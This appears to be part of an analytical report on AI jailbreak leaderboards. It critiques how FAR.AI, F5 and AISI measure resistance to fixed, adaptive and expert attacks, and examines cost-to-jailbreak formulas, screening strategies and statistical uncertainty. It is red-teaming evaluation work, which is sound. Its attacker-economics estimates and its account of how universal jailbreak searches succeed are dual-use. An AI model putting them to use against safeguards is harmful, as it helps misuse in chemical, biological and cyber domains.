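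Leaving out adaptive attacks matters most for the strongest systems. Developers can most easily prepare for fixed attacks based on public methods, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks tend to stop making progress against robust targets. An adaptive attacker can learn from each refusal. When all the fixed attacks fail, as they did on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the test cannot show whether a slightly better attack would succeed or whether breaking the system would take months of work.

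FAR.AI's 1,500 variants produced no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5. But AISI had already developed one for cyber requests in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Those updates may explain some of the difference between the two results.

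GPT-5.6 seems to follow the same pattern. The security vendor Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's system card for the model, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI's result of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with this, because FAR.AI tested only the attacks on a fixed list.

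*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) directly compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Anthropic's models. It used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and a panel of three judge models checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed attempts to disguise a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that the program revised repeatedly, so a leaderboard that tested only fixed disguises would have missed most of them.

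Even another list of known attacks can give a different result. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security vendor 0DIN worked on Claude Fable 5 on its first day. The same testing found 91 that worked on Claude Opus 4.8, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. These counts are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's, since a jailbreak can work without reaching the 75% bar. Fable 5's safeguards may also have changed between the two tests, because Anthropic withdrew the model in June and redeployed it before FAR.AI tested it.

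None of this makes it likely that Gemini or Grok is safer than the two leaders. AISI's testing also found a wide gap between systems that fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks and systems that took specialists many hours to break. The fixed list may misstate the size of this gap, and it cannot rank the two leaders against each other.

### Measuring attacks in expert time

Expert time can separate systems that all withstand a fixed list. The tester records how long a skilled person works before finding a universal jailbreak, using whatever methods seem promising. The published figures vary enormously:

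| Source | What the attackers faced | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Biological requests, first of two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes |
| AISI | Biological requests, second of the two systems | Over 7 hours |
| Davies | A narrow set of biological requests to one model | About 5 hours |
| Davies | Other harmful requests to the same model | About 10 minutes |
| The Decoder, on AISI's test | Cyber requests to GPT-5.5 | 6 hours |
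| Gleave | Current systems from OpenAI and Anthropic | Weeks |

AISI describes the rise from ten minutes to over seven hours as about a 40-fold increase in expert effort. The attacker broke the first system with a publicly known method but had to develop a new one for the second. The difference shows progress in safeguards, but also a weakness of the measure. The ten minutes include finding and applying the known method, but not the time someone else spent discovering it. Once an attack on the second system became public, another person might also need only ten minutes to break it.

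Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. His team had spent two years attacking frontier models by the time of the talk, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. The time also depends on what counts as success. In its comparisons of providers and domains, AISI counted a jailbreak as successful only when it produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. FAR.AI does not check accuracy, so the same attacker might meet its standard sooner.

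Gleave's estimate is hard to reconcile with the times for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If "weeks" means two 40-hour weeks, his team needs 80 hours for work that took AISI six on GPT-5.5 (own arithmetic). He may be counting calendar time, including waits for automated searches. AISI's times are also for cyber requests, where he says safeguards still have major gaps. Its testers found the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks before launch, and OpenAI had fixed those attacks by the time outsiders could try. Overall, a practised team seems to need only hours in some cases, while a capable outsider may need weeks once the known attacks have been fixed.

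Anthropic reports the total time people spent attacking its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it trains to detect harmful exchanges, while AISI measures the time to a first success. The title of the paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), whose method Timm and colleagues followed when writing their rubrics, gives the total as "thousands of hours of red teaming". Totals can mislead when many people each contribute a little. If 100 people spend 30 hours each, they work 3,000 hours in all (own arithmetic), but nobody has tried what one person could do in 300. Many of them may also spend their first hours repeating the same failed ideas.

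### Reporting several attackers on one board

A board does not have to choose a single attacker. It could report results for several, from a person who merely repeats a question to a team of specialists:

| Attacker | What the board runs | What it keeps equal | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent amateur | Plain harmful requests, repeated ten times | Requests and attempts | Share of requests answered |
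| Amateur with a toolkit | Fixed attacks composed at random | The list of attacks | Share that are universal |
| Experienced attacker | Fixed attacks composed by several experts | The list, and the number from each expert | Each expert's hit rate |
| Adaptive program | Automated attacks revised after each answer | Queries and starting prompts | Queries needed for the first universal jailbreak |
| Specialist | A person free to use any method | Working hours and tools | Hours needed for the first universal jailbreak |

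FAR.AI already tests the first two attackers, and it tests the third with one expert. PRISM Eval covers parts of the fourth test by measuring the effort an automated attacker needs. Combining these tests on one board would show whether a system's rank changes as attackers improve. A developer that had blocked every public attack but little else might lead in the first three rows and fall behind in the fourth.

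The specialist test would need the most care, because specialists will carry over what they learn from one system to the next. With four systems, a board could hire four specialists and have each attack all four in a different order, so that each system came first, second, third and fourth once. At up to 40 hours per system, this would take at most 640 hours of specialist time, or 16 working weeks, for one domain (own arithmetic). The specialists should record which successful attacks they knew beforehand and which they developed during the test. If no specialist succeeded against a system, the board would publish "none in 40 hours" for it, which is a lower bound on the time needed.

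The adaptive program should get the same number of queries against every system, even if they cost more on some. Otherwise, a system could appear more resistant just because its queries cost more. The leaderboard should also report how many systems' safeguards the program had broken after, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries, since a single limit would create the same problem as the one-hour and ten-hour limits on human effort.

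The fixed list would still be useful once these adaptive tests existed. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and also runs new automated attacks. A board could likewise repeat some fixed attacks in each edition to see whether old weaknesses had returned, and use the adaptive tests to look for new ones.

The board should rank systems separately for each attacker, because any average would depend on how much weight it gave to amateurs and specialists. It should leave a cell blank if it has not run that test. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the first three rows would hold FAR.AI's results from July, and the last two would be blank.

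## Turning attack effort into a cost figure

Hours of expert work and numbers of queries mean little to most readers, so FAR.AI also reports a dollar figure. This "cost to jailbreak" estimates what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak, and a higher cost counts as a sign of stronger safeguards. Timm and colleagues calculate it in two ways, which give very different results, such as $24 and $206 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain.

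### Two figures for one search

The simpler figure is the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI divides the money it spent on random attacks against a system by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini, so the whole search cost about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini (own arithmetic).

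FAR.AI also calculates an average for each domain, and Grok's lowest is the $24 for cyber. A domain's average can be lower than the overall average because the latter counts each jailbreak only once, even if it works in several domains. Suppose testers spend $1,000 in each of two domains and find the same ten jailbreaks in both. Each domain's average is $100, but the overall average is $200.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* misdescribes the overall figure when it says $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". Random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and most of the jailbreaks it found in other domains worked in only one.

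Timm and colleagues want a more elaborate figure because a real attacker needs one jailbreak, not hundreds, and because the average counts minor variations on one jailbreak as separate finds. They therefore model an attacker who tries candidate attacks one at a time. The attacker gives each a short screening test, runs a longer test on those that pass, and stops at the first one confirmed as universal. The $206 for Grok in cyber is this modelled cost.

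The first reason is not very convincing. Someone who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first success will spend, on average, about the cost of the whole search divided by the number of successes, which is what the simple average already measures. The two figures differ mainly because the modelled attacker runs different tests and the model corrects for near-duplicates.

Which domain looks weakest also depends on the figure used. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, but by the modelled cost it is the most expensive of the four in which random search found anything. Timm and colleagues are right that the choice of method does not change the order of the models, but a developer deciding which domain to repair first would draw opposite conclusions from the two figures.

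### How the modelled cost is built

The modelled cost multiplies four quantities:

Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × D

Here c is the average price of one attempt, meaning one harmful request sent with an attack applied. It depends on the tokens used and the developer's API prices.

The square brackets contain the average number of attempts spent on each candidate. Every candidate first goes through the same eight-request screen as in FAR.AI's own test. The share that passes, s, is tried on 95 more requests, for a total of 103 each. If 5% pass, the average candidate takes 12.75 attempts (own arithmetic).

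The attacker works through N ÷ W candidates before finding a universal one, where N is the number in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests. The researchers estimate each candidate's chance of passing from its measured success rate, then add up the chances to get W. They first adjust the success rates used for the longer test, so that rates of 50% or below become 0% and rates of 90% or above become 100%.

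D is the correction for near-duplicates, which raises the cost when the successful candidates resemble one another.

The figure of 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. The attacker wants to tell a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works at least 85% of the time. Timm and colleagues allow a 5% chance of accepting an attack whose true rate is only 75%, and they want an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. On the bell curve, these error rates correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations, so the sample needed is:

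[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

Rounding up gives 103.

The modelled attacker pays for a sample of 103 but does not apply the pass threshold that the calculation requires. To keep false acceptances to 5%, the attacker would have to demand about 85 successes out of 103 (82%), but the model accepts 78. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 75% would reach 78 successes about 48% of the time, or 37% after the researchers' adjustment to success rates (own arithmetic).

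### An invented case

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 candidates and each attempt costs 10 cents. Forty of the candidates work on 90% of requests, and the other 960 work on 10%. The results below are my own calculations.

1. Practically all of the 40 good candidates pass the eight-request screen, and about five of the poor ones pass by luck. The pass rate is about 4.5%.
2. The average candidate therefore takes 8 + 0.045 × 95, or about 12.3 attempts, and costs $1.23.
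3. All 40 good candidates would pass the longer test, so the attacker works through 1,000 ÷ 40, or 25 candidates on average. That costs about $31.
4. Suppose the 40 good candidates fall into ten groups of four near-identical attacks, with nothing in common between groups. The model then counts ten distinct successes instead of 40, so D is 4 and the cost rises to about $123.

An attacker who skipped the screen and ran the full 103 requests on every candidate would pay about $1,030. Timm and colleagues call this person a "blind" attacker and publish both costs for each domain:

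| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosive | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

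For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both costs are "more than $14,200" in every domain.

### The doubtful correction for near-duplicates

Timm and colleagues measure how similar two candidates are by taking the building blocks that appear in either one and calculating the share that appear in both. They ignore blocks that every candidate contains. They argue that if ten successful attacks are variations on one idea, the system has only one real weakness, and an attacker is searching for one slightly larger target instead of ten scattered ones.

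But if 40 of 1,000 candidates work, a random search will take about 25 tries to find one, whether the 40 are all different or nearly identical. In the invented case, the correction quadruples the cost figure although the attacker's expected spending has not changed.

The correction gives absurd results in an extreme case. If all 1,000 candidates worked perfectly and any two shared a quarter of their building blocks, the attacker would succeed with the first candidate, yet D would be about 250 and the modelled cost would be that of testing about 250 candidates (own arithmetic). When successful attacks overlap this much, finding more of them hardly lowers the modelled cost. This may be why cyber looks cheap for Grok by the simple average but expensive in the model, although Timm and colleagues do not publish the size of the correction for each domain.

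Similarity does matter to developers, because one repair may stop ten similar attacks, whereas unrelated attacks may each need their own. A leaderboard could therefore publish the number of distinct weaknesses without including it in the attacker's costs.

### What "more than $14,200" means

When random search finds no universal jailbreak, W is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues replace W with the largest number of successes that the test could plausibly have missed, using a method known as the rule of three. If a share r of all candidates works, the chance that n random candidates all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives approximately:

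r = 3 ÷ n

For 1,000 candidates, the limit is about 0.3%, as mentioned earlier, so the attacker would have to try at least 334 candidates on average (our calculation). Converting this number into dollars gives a lower bound on the cost.

Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak if one exists. This claim is too strong, because the bound applies to average spending and some attackers will by luck spend less. If the true average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed before spending $1,420 (own arithmetic).

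The bound also depends on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random candidates without success, the bound would have been about ten times as high, even though the safeguards would be no stronger. A small test can only give a low bound, so $14,200 is not an estimate of what it would cost to break either leading system.

### A lower bound that does not fit the formula

All four systems have the same lower bound wherever random search found nothing. Systems with different API prices should have different lower bounds, because the price per attempt is one of the four quantities in the formula.

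Screening should also lower the bound. In the eight cases where the table gives actual estimates, screening reduces the cost by a factor of 4.6 to 10.7 (own arithmetic), but where it gives a lower bound, screening makes no difference. If almost no candidates pass an eight-request screen, the average candidate should take about eight attempts instead of 103, and the bound should fall to about a thirteenth of its value (own arithmetic). But when Timm and colleagues varied the length of the screen from zero to 30 requests, the bound stayed between $13,900 and $14,200.

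The $14,200 figure is also hard to explain. FAR.AI's random search sent Grok 4.5 at least 40,000 attacked requests for about $3,650, so each request cost at most about nine cents on average. At that price, trying 334 candidates would cost about $240 with eight requests each, or about $3,100 with all 103 (own arithmetic, not corrected for duplicates), both far below $14,200. An attacker who skipped the screen would spend $14,200 only if each request cost about 41 cents.

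The researchers may have used the same price of about 41 cents for every system and a calculation in which nearly every candidate passes the screen. This is a guess, but it would roughly reproduce the published numbers. The July report does not explain the mismatch.

The mismatch affects how large the gap between the systems appears. At 41 cents an attempt, with almost nothing passing the screen, the formula would give a lower bound of about $1,100. That is 2 to 11 times the screened estimates for Grok and Gemini, while the published bound is 24 to 139 times those estimates (own arithmetic).

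Another problem with FAR.AI's headline claim of a spread of "over a hundredfold" is that it compares Grok's simple average of $58 with a lower bound from the modelled cost. The equivalent lower bound for the simple average would be one third of what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against each leading system. For that bound to reach $14,200, FAR.AI would have had to spend about $42,500 on each system (own arithmetic).

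The order of the systems depends only on the jailbreak counts, so this doubt affects only the estimate of how many times harder the two leaders are to break.

### How much the settings change the cost

Timm and colleagues checked the modelled cost by changing one setting at a time and taking the median of the five domain costs for each system. The length of the screen had the largest effect. These are some of their results:

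| Requests in the screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 | Gemini's cost divided by Grok's (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,300 | $925 | 3.6 |
| 2 | $452 | $177 | 2.6 |
| 3 | $285 | $122 | 2.3 |
| 8 (used for the published figures) | $393 | $164 | 2.4 |
| 30 | $979 | $323 | 3.0 |

A short screen saves money because it eliminates most bad candidates after a few requests. Three requests work better than two because a candidate has to succeed on at least half, which takes two successes out of three but only one out of two.

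Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini at every setting, and the two leaders always stayed at their lower bound. This is good evidence that the researchers' choice of settings does not affect the order, though it clearly affects the dollar amounts. Gemini's varies more than elevenfold (own arithmetic).

These changes are large enough to alter FAR.AI's cost labels. It calls safeguards "weak" below $500, "moderate" from $500 to $5,000 and "strong" above that. Gemini's cyber safeguards are moderate against an attacker who screens candidates but strong against one who does not, although the safeguards and the attacks are the same in both cases.

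The cost of the longer test also rises roughly in proportion to its sample size. A sample of 21 is enough for an attacker to distinguish success rates 20 percentage points apart, but a five-point difference requires 441 (own calculation of the margins).

In another test, Timm and colleagues raised the success rate required of a universal jailbreak from 60% to 90%, and the modelled cost fell. That makes little sense for a measure of difficulty, because a more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find, and fewer candidates did qualify. But the formula requires a smaller sample to confirm a higher rate, 25 requests at 90% compared with 142 at 60% (own arithmetic), and the saving on confirmation outweighed the added cost of the longer search.

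The researchers reported no tests that changed the API prices or removed the correction for near-duplicates. Every test also used results from the same pool of attacks, so the tests cannot show whether the order would hold against other attacks.

### What the dollars leave out

Both figures cover API fees but not the attacker's time. Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that a jailbreak for Gemini or Grok cost less than $300 "in API credits". At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, 35 minutes of work would cost as much as the $58 in fees for Grok 4.5 (own arithmetic).

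The figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools for free, including the program that combines the building blocks, a set of harmful requests to test them on, and a judge to score the answers. According to FAR.AI's launch post, some of the building blocks can be found online in about fifteen minutes. Assembling the rest would take much longer, and someone with little technical knowledge might not recognize when an answer is plausible but useless. Timm and colleagues therefore say that the figures show only relative difficulty for attackers without these tools, and the launch post warns that the figures are not market prices.

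Detection and bans could add much more to the attacker's costs. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search takes about 16 candidates. The attacker would send about 220 harmful requests, eight for each candidate and 95 more to confirm the successful one. If the developer closed an account after every 20 harmful requests, the attacker would need about 11 accounts. At $20 each, the accounts would cost $220, nearly four times the API fees. If each account required the $500 deposit that Gleave has suggested, and the developer kept it after a ban, the accounts would cost $5,500 (own arithmetic).

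The published cost is too high in part because it leaves out some factors that would lower it. An attacker with a single question can stop as soon as one answer is good enough, without confirming that the jailbreak works on 75% of other requests. A skilled attacker can also avoid most of the random search. The launch post calls its figures "optimistic" for this reason.

This matters most for the strongest systems, where expert labour may be much cheaper than random search. At the assumed wage, the five hours Davies reported for biological misuse would cost $500, and AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 would cost $600. Two full weeks of work on one of the current leaders, the low end of Gleave's estimate of "weeks", would cost $8,000 (own arithmetic). The $14,200 is therefore a lower bound only for someone searching at random with FAR.AI's tools.

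### Why a more expensive API looks safer

The cost to jailbreak has the same weakness as any attack budget set in money, because a developer could double its score by doubling its prices. Longer answers and more reasoning also raise the cost of each attempt, whether or not they make the system harder to break. If a developer does not charge for requests that its input filter blocks, a better filter lowers the average price per attempt, which partly hides the improvement.

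In FAR.AI's results, Gemini's simple average cost is 4.8 times Grok's, but a random search needs only 3.5 times as many candidates to break Gemini as to break Grok. The rest of the difference comes from the cost of testing each candidate, which was about $5.00 on Gemini and $3.65 on Grok. At Grok's cost per candidate, Gemini's average would have been about $203 instead of $278 (own arithmetic).

The simplest way to remove prices is to count attempts. PRISM Eval does this on its board, which reports the average number of attempts that an automated attacker needs. A similar figure can be calculated from FAR.AI's first stage, in which each system received 40,000 randomly composed attack requests:

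| Model | First-stage requests per universal jailbreak found (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | about 630 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 2,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | more than 13,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | more than 13,000 |

The last two rows use the rule of three, so every row uses the same method and no row depends on prices. By this measure, the leaders are at least 21 times as hard to break as Grok and at least six times as hard as Gemini (own arithmetic). These ratios are much smaller than those in the published dollar figures, but they are better supported.

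### Computing effort and curves of success

Counting attempts is an imperfect measure of effort because one attempt can take far more work than another. A fixed attack only has to be sent, while an adaptive one may need another model to study the last answer and write a new prompt. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures effort by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run the model under attack, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge. A rough estimate for each model is two operations per parameter for every token it processes. The idea comes from computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the amount of computing needed to break it.

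They tested ten open models with fixed templates, adaptive rewriting by another model, and a method that needs access to the weights. Against one model without safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten steps. But the method that needs the weights took 6.4 times as much computing as the templates to succeed on half the requests, and most of that difference would not show up in a count of steps.

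Measuring attack effort in computing avoids any dependence on prices, but it makes large models look safer, much as measuring it in dollars makes expensive models look safer. When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of one model with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the attack method that needs the weights took 20 times as much computing to succeed half the time on the larger one. But each step takes roughly 15 times as much computing on the larger model because it is about that many times the size, so extra steps account for a factor of only about 1.3 (own arithmetic). The larger model did resist somewhat better, as 73% of attacks on it succeeded within ten steps, compared with 99% on the smaller one.

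A public leaderboard cannot easily use this unit for commercial systems, because outsiders would need to know each system's parameter count. Ehghaghi and colleagues leave such systems for later work. Tokens are a practical substitute, because a tester can count the tokens sent and received, and anyone can later convert those counts to a cost at current prices.

Whatever the unit, a single number doesn't show how the chance of success grows with effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of successful attacks against the computation used so far. For one model and a version with additional safety training, the curves crossed under adaptive attack. The original was harder to break on a small budget, but after ten steps the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests to it, compared with 75% for the safety-trained version. A leaderboard that tested only a small budget would have ranked the original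 as safer, even though a patient attacker would succeed against it more often.

A curve can also level off. When the researchers prepared attacks on a small open model and used them against a larger one, the success rate rose quickly to about 15% and stayed there. The cost of reaching 50% was therefore infinite, although about one request in seven got a harmful answer at little expense.

The next table uses FAR.AI's results to roughly estimate the chance that an attacker using random search would find at least one universal jailbreak before running out of money. The estimates assume that every candidate has the same chance of success and costs the same to test. For the leaders, they use the published lower bound of $14,200, despite the doubts about it. The percentages are this report's own calculations.

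| Budget for API fees | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 16% | 4% | at most 0.1% |
| $50 | 59% | 17% | at most 0.4% |
| $100 | 83% | 30% | at most 0.7% |
| $500 | over 99% | 84% | at most 3.5% |
| $5,000 | over 99% | over 99% | at most 30% |

Grok and Gemini differ greatly for an attacker with $50 but hardly at all for one with $5,000. If the correct lower bound for the leaders were nearer $1,100, the last column would rise to at most 37% at $500 and 99% at $5,000 (own arithmetic). FAR.AI could settle which bound is correct by publishing the number of attempts, the tokens used and the price per token for each system.

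## Ranking, statistical uncertainty and repeated testing

A leaderboard ranks models using counts and costs, and most readers remember the ranking. FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A different 1,000 random variants would have given somewhat different counts, so a difference between two models supports ranking one above the other only if it is larger than chance could easily produce.

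### How far chance could move the counts

Timm and colleagues express this uncertainty with Wilson intervals. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. If a share p of n attacks succeeds, the interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down when nothing succeeds, because it then gives a margin of zero. These are the Wilson intervals for FAR.AI's results (own arithmetic):

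| Model | Random variants, share universal | 95% interval | Expert variants, share universal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 5.0–8.0% | 77% | 73–80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 1.1–2.8% | 46% | 42–51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0–0.4% | 0% | 0–0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0–0.4% | 0% | 0–0.8% |

(The rule of three gave a limit of 0.3% for the two leaders because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.)

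The intervals for Grok and Gemini do not overlap. Because both systems faced the same variants, a better comparison counts only the variants that worked on one and not the other. The evidence for a real difference is weakest if no variant worked on both, in which case the split is 63 to 18. If the two systems were equally weak, a split that uneven would occur about once in a million tests (own arithmetic).

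Running the same variants again would also change the counts, because a model does not give the same answer every time. An attack that succeeds 75% of the time would reach the required 54 successes out of 72 in about 55% of reruns (own arithmetic). Some of Grok's 63 variants would fall below the threshold, and others would reach it. FAR.AI could measure how much the results change by running the whole test twice on one system.

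### Why shared building blocks widen the uncertainty

The intervals in the table estimate what share of all the attacks that FAR.AI's program could assemble from its 67 building blocks would work. The 1,000 variants are a fair random sample of those attacks. But most readers want to know how well a system resists public jailbreak methods in general. For that purpose, the list of blocks is itself a sample, and it contains only 23 core strategies. If all 18 of Gemini's jailbreaks used the same two strategies, and the researchers had not happened to collect those two, random search would have found no jailbreaks for Gemini either.

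Statisticians allow for such clustering with a correction called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of variants in each group, and r measures how much results within a group resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). FAR.AI's program built about 43 variants on each core strategy. With a modest r of 0.1, the design effect is about 5.2, so the 1,000 variants carry as much information as about 190 independent attacks. The value of r is only an illustration, but it changes the intervals a good deal (own arithmetic):

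| Model | Interval for 1,000 independent variants | Interval for 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 5.0–8.0% | 3.6–10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1–2.8% | 0.7–4.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0–0.4% | 0–2.0% |

Gemini's interval now overlaps with those of its neighbours on both sides, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is real. Compared directly, Grok and Gemini would still be about 2.2 standard errors apart, slightly more than the usual significance threshold of 1.96 (own arithmetic). Gemini's place below the leaders is much more certain, because 231 of the expert's variants worked on Gemini and none worked on the leaders.

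The correction matters most for the leading models' zeros. If the 23 core strategies are treated as the sample, a model that withstands all of them could still be vulnerable to up to 14% of similar strategies (own arithmetic). Even this estimate assumes that the 23 are typical of strategies in general.

The intervals for the expert's variants don't account for how much the results would vary from one expert to another, which is probably the larger source of uncertainty.

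### Ties and bands

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the board as a ranking from least to most secure, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are tied because the test was too easy to separate them.

If a rerun found a few jailbreaks on only one of the two systems, that would not settle their order either. Showing that their hit rates differ at the usual 5% level would require six jailbreaks on one system and none on the other (own arithmetic). Even a single jailbreak would still matter, because it would show that the system had failed FAR.AI's Minimal Standard.

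The tie on FAR.AI's board is easy to see because both counts are zero. Ties are harder to spot when a board prints scores to two decimal places. In a late-2026 edition, F5, which scores models from 0 to 100, ranked Qwen 3.8-Max sixth with 92.31 and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh with 92.30. Only 1.53 points separated third place from ninth (own arithmetic), and the table showed no intervals. For comparison, F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 1.95 points between June and July. If changes of that size are common, the models ranked third to ninth belong in one group.

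Bands avoid false precision by giving similar systems the same label, but they also give different labels to similar results on either side of a boundary. Under Timm and colleagues' cost bands, Gemini's nuclear safeguards are weak at $393 and its cyber safeguards are moderate at $581, although that difference is small compared with the effect of the assumed screening method.

A board could instead show the range of ranks that the evidence allows for each system. FAR.AI's four systems would be ranked 1–2, 1–2, 3 and 4. Ranges also work when A can't be separated from B, or B from C, but A is clearly better than C. Bands that separate A from C must also separate B from at least one of them, despite the near-tie. With ranges, A would be ranked 1–2, B 1–3 and C 2–3.

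### Why Grok 4.3's score jumped on F5's board

A score can change by chance, but also because the system or the test has changed. On F5's leaderboard, for example, the company's research group, F5 Labs, gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July 2026, the lowest among the latest flagship models. In August, F5 Labs (2026) reported 70.28 for the same model without explaining the rise.

F5 acquired the leaderboard when it bought CalypsoAI, an AI security company. The leaderboard's main score, the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), is a composite. According to F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards*, the score distinguishes simple from complex attacks and accounts for how much harm an attack could do and how little computing it takes to break the model. The introduction gives no formula for the score. F5 adds more than 10,000 new attack prompts to its library each month.

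Both articles give scores for four models, and all four rose:

| Model | July | August | Change (own arithmetic) | Share of the gap to 100 that closed (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.62 | +4.54 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 97.40 | +4.86 | 65% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.58 | 74.65 | +28.07 | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 70.28 | +54.03 | 65% |

Each model closed between half and two thirds of its distance to a perfect score (last column), so Grok's rise looks exceptional only in points. Three unrelated developers are unlikely to have all improved their safeguards by similar proportions in one month. A change in F5's attacks, scoring or settings is a more likely explanation.

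The best evidence is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose score rose by 28 points even though its developer cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded. A company hosting the model for F5 could have added a filter, but that would not explain the other three. So the test probably changed. Grok 4.3 may not have changed at all, but four models are too few to rule out some improvement.

In August 2025, CalypsoAI (2025) replaced all 10,000 of its prompts with prompts written by AI agents. Scores across more than 50 models fell by an average of 12.5% from the month before, and even the strongest models did worse. The new prompts are a far more likely cause than an industry-wide decline in safeguards within a month.

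F5 tends instead to attribute changes in its scores to developers. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) reports that one model, which it does not name, lost more than 29 points in a month, and that another moved by more than 55 over a longer period. As it warns, developers can update filters and standing instructions without changing a model's name. But F5 also changes its own attacks, and it added a new one in July, the same month that the scores of Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 fell. Without a fixed set of attacks, neither F5 nor its readers can tell how much of a change in score came from the developer.

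### Comparing two versions of Grok

Comparing scores from different editions can reverse a conclusion. Grok 4.5 entered F5's board in August with a score of 45.20, which was 25 points below Grok 4.3's score in the same edition but far above Grok 4.3's score from July. Only the comparison within the August edition is fair, because both models were presumably tested on the August version of the test.

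FAR.AI used the same 1,500 variants on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, two weeks apart, and its results mostly agree with F5's August edition. Random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 did clearly better only in biology, where the expert's count fell from ten to none.

The biology result is good evidence that SpaceXAI fixed something in that domain, but weaker evidence that the domain is now secure. If the two versions were equally weak, all ten differences would favour the newer one by chance about once in 500 tests (own arithmetic). That is rare enough to be convincing even though FAR.AI compared five domains, one of which was likely to look unusual. But the same expert composed all ten attacks and may have reused the same few blocks in them, so one repair could have stopped all ten.

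A single overall score for each version would have hidden this. Leaderboards that compare versions should therefore report a separate score for each domain and test both versions in the same edition.

### Where F5 and FAR.AI agree

The two boards have the same models at the top and bottom. Claude Fable 5 led F5's August table with 98.01, and Grok 4.5 came last. F5 wrote its own attacks and covers many subjects besides weapons, so this match makes it less likely that either result is an accident of FAR.AI's method.

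FAR.AI's and F5's results differ on OpenAI. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts OpenAI level with Anthropic. In F5's July table, the current flagships of OpenAI, Google and xAI all scored below an open-weight Nvidia model (83.68), while three Anthropic models scored above it. F5's August additions from OpenAI were GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, which cannot be compared directly with FAR.AI's result for Sol.

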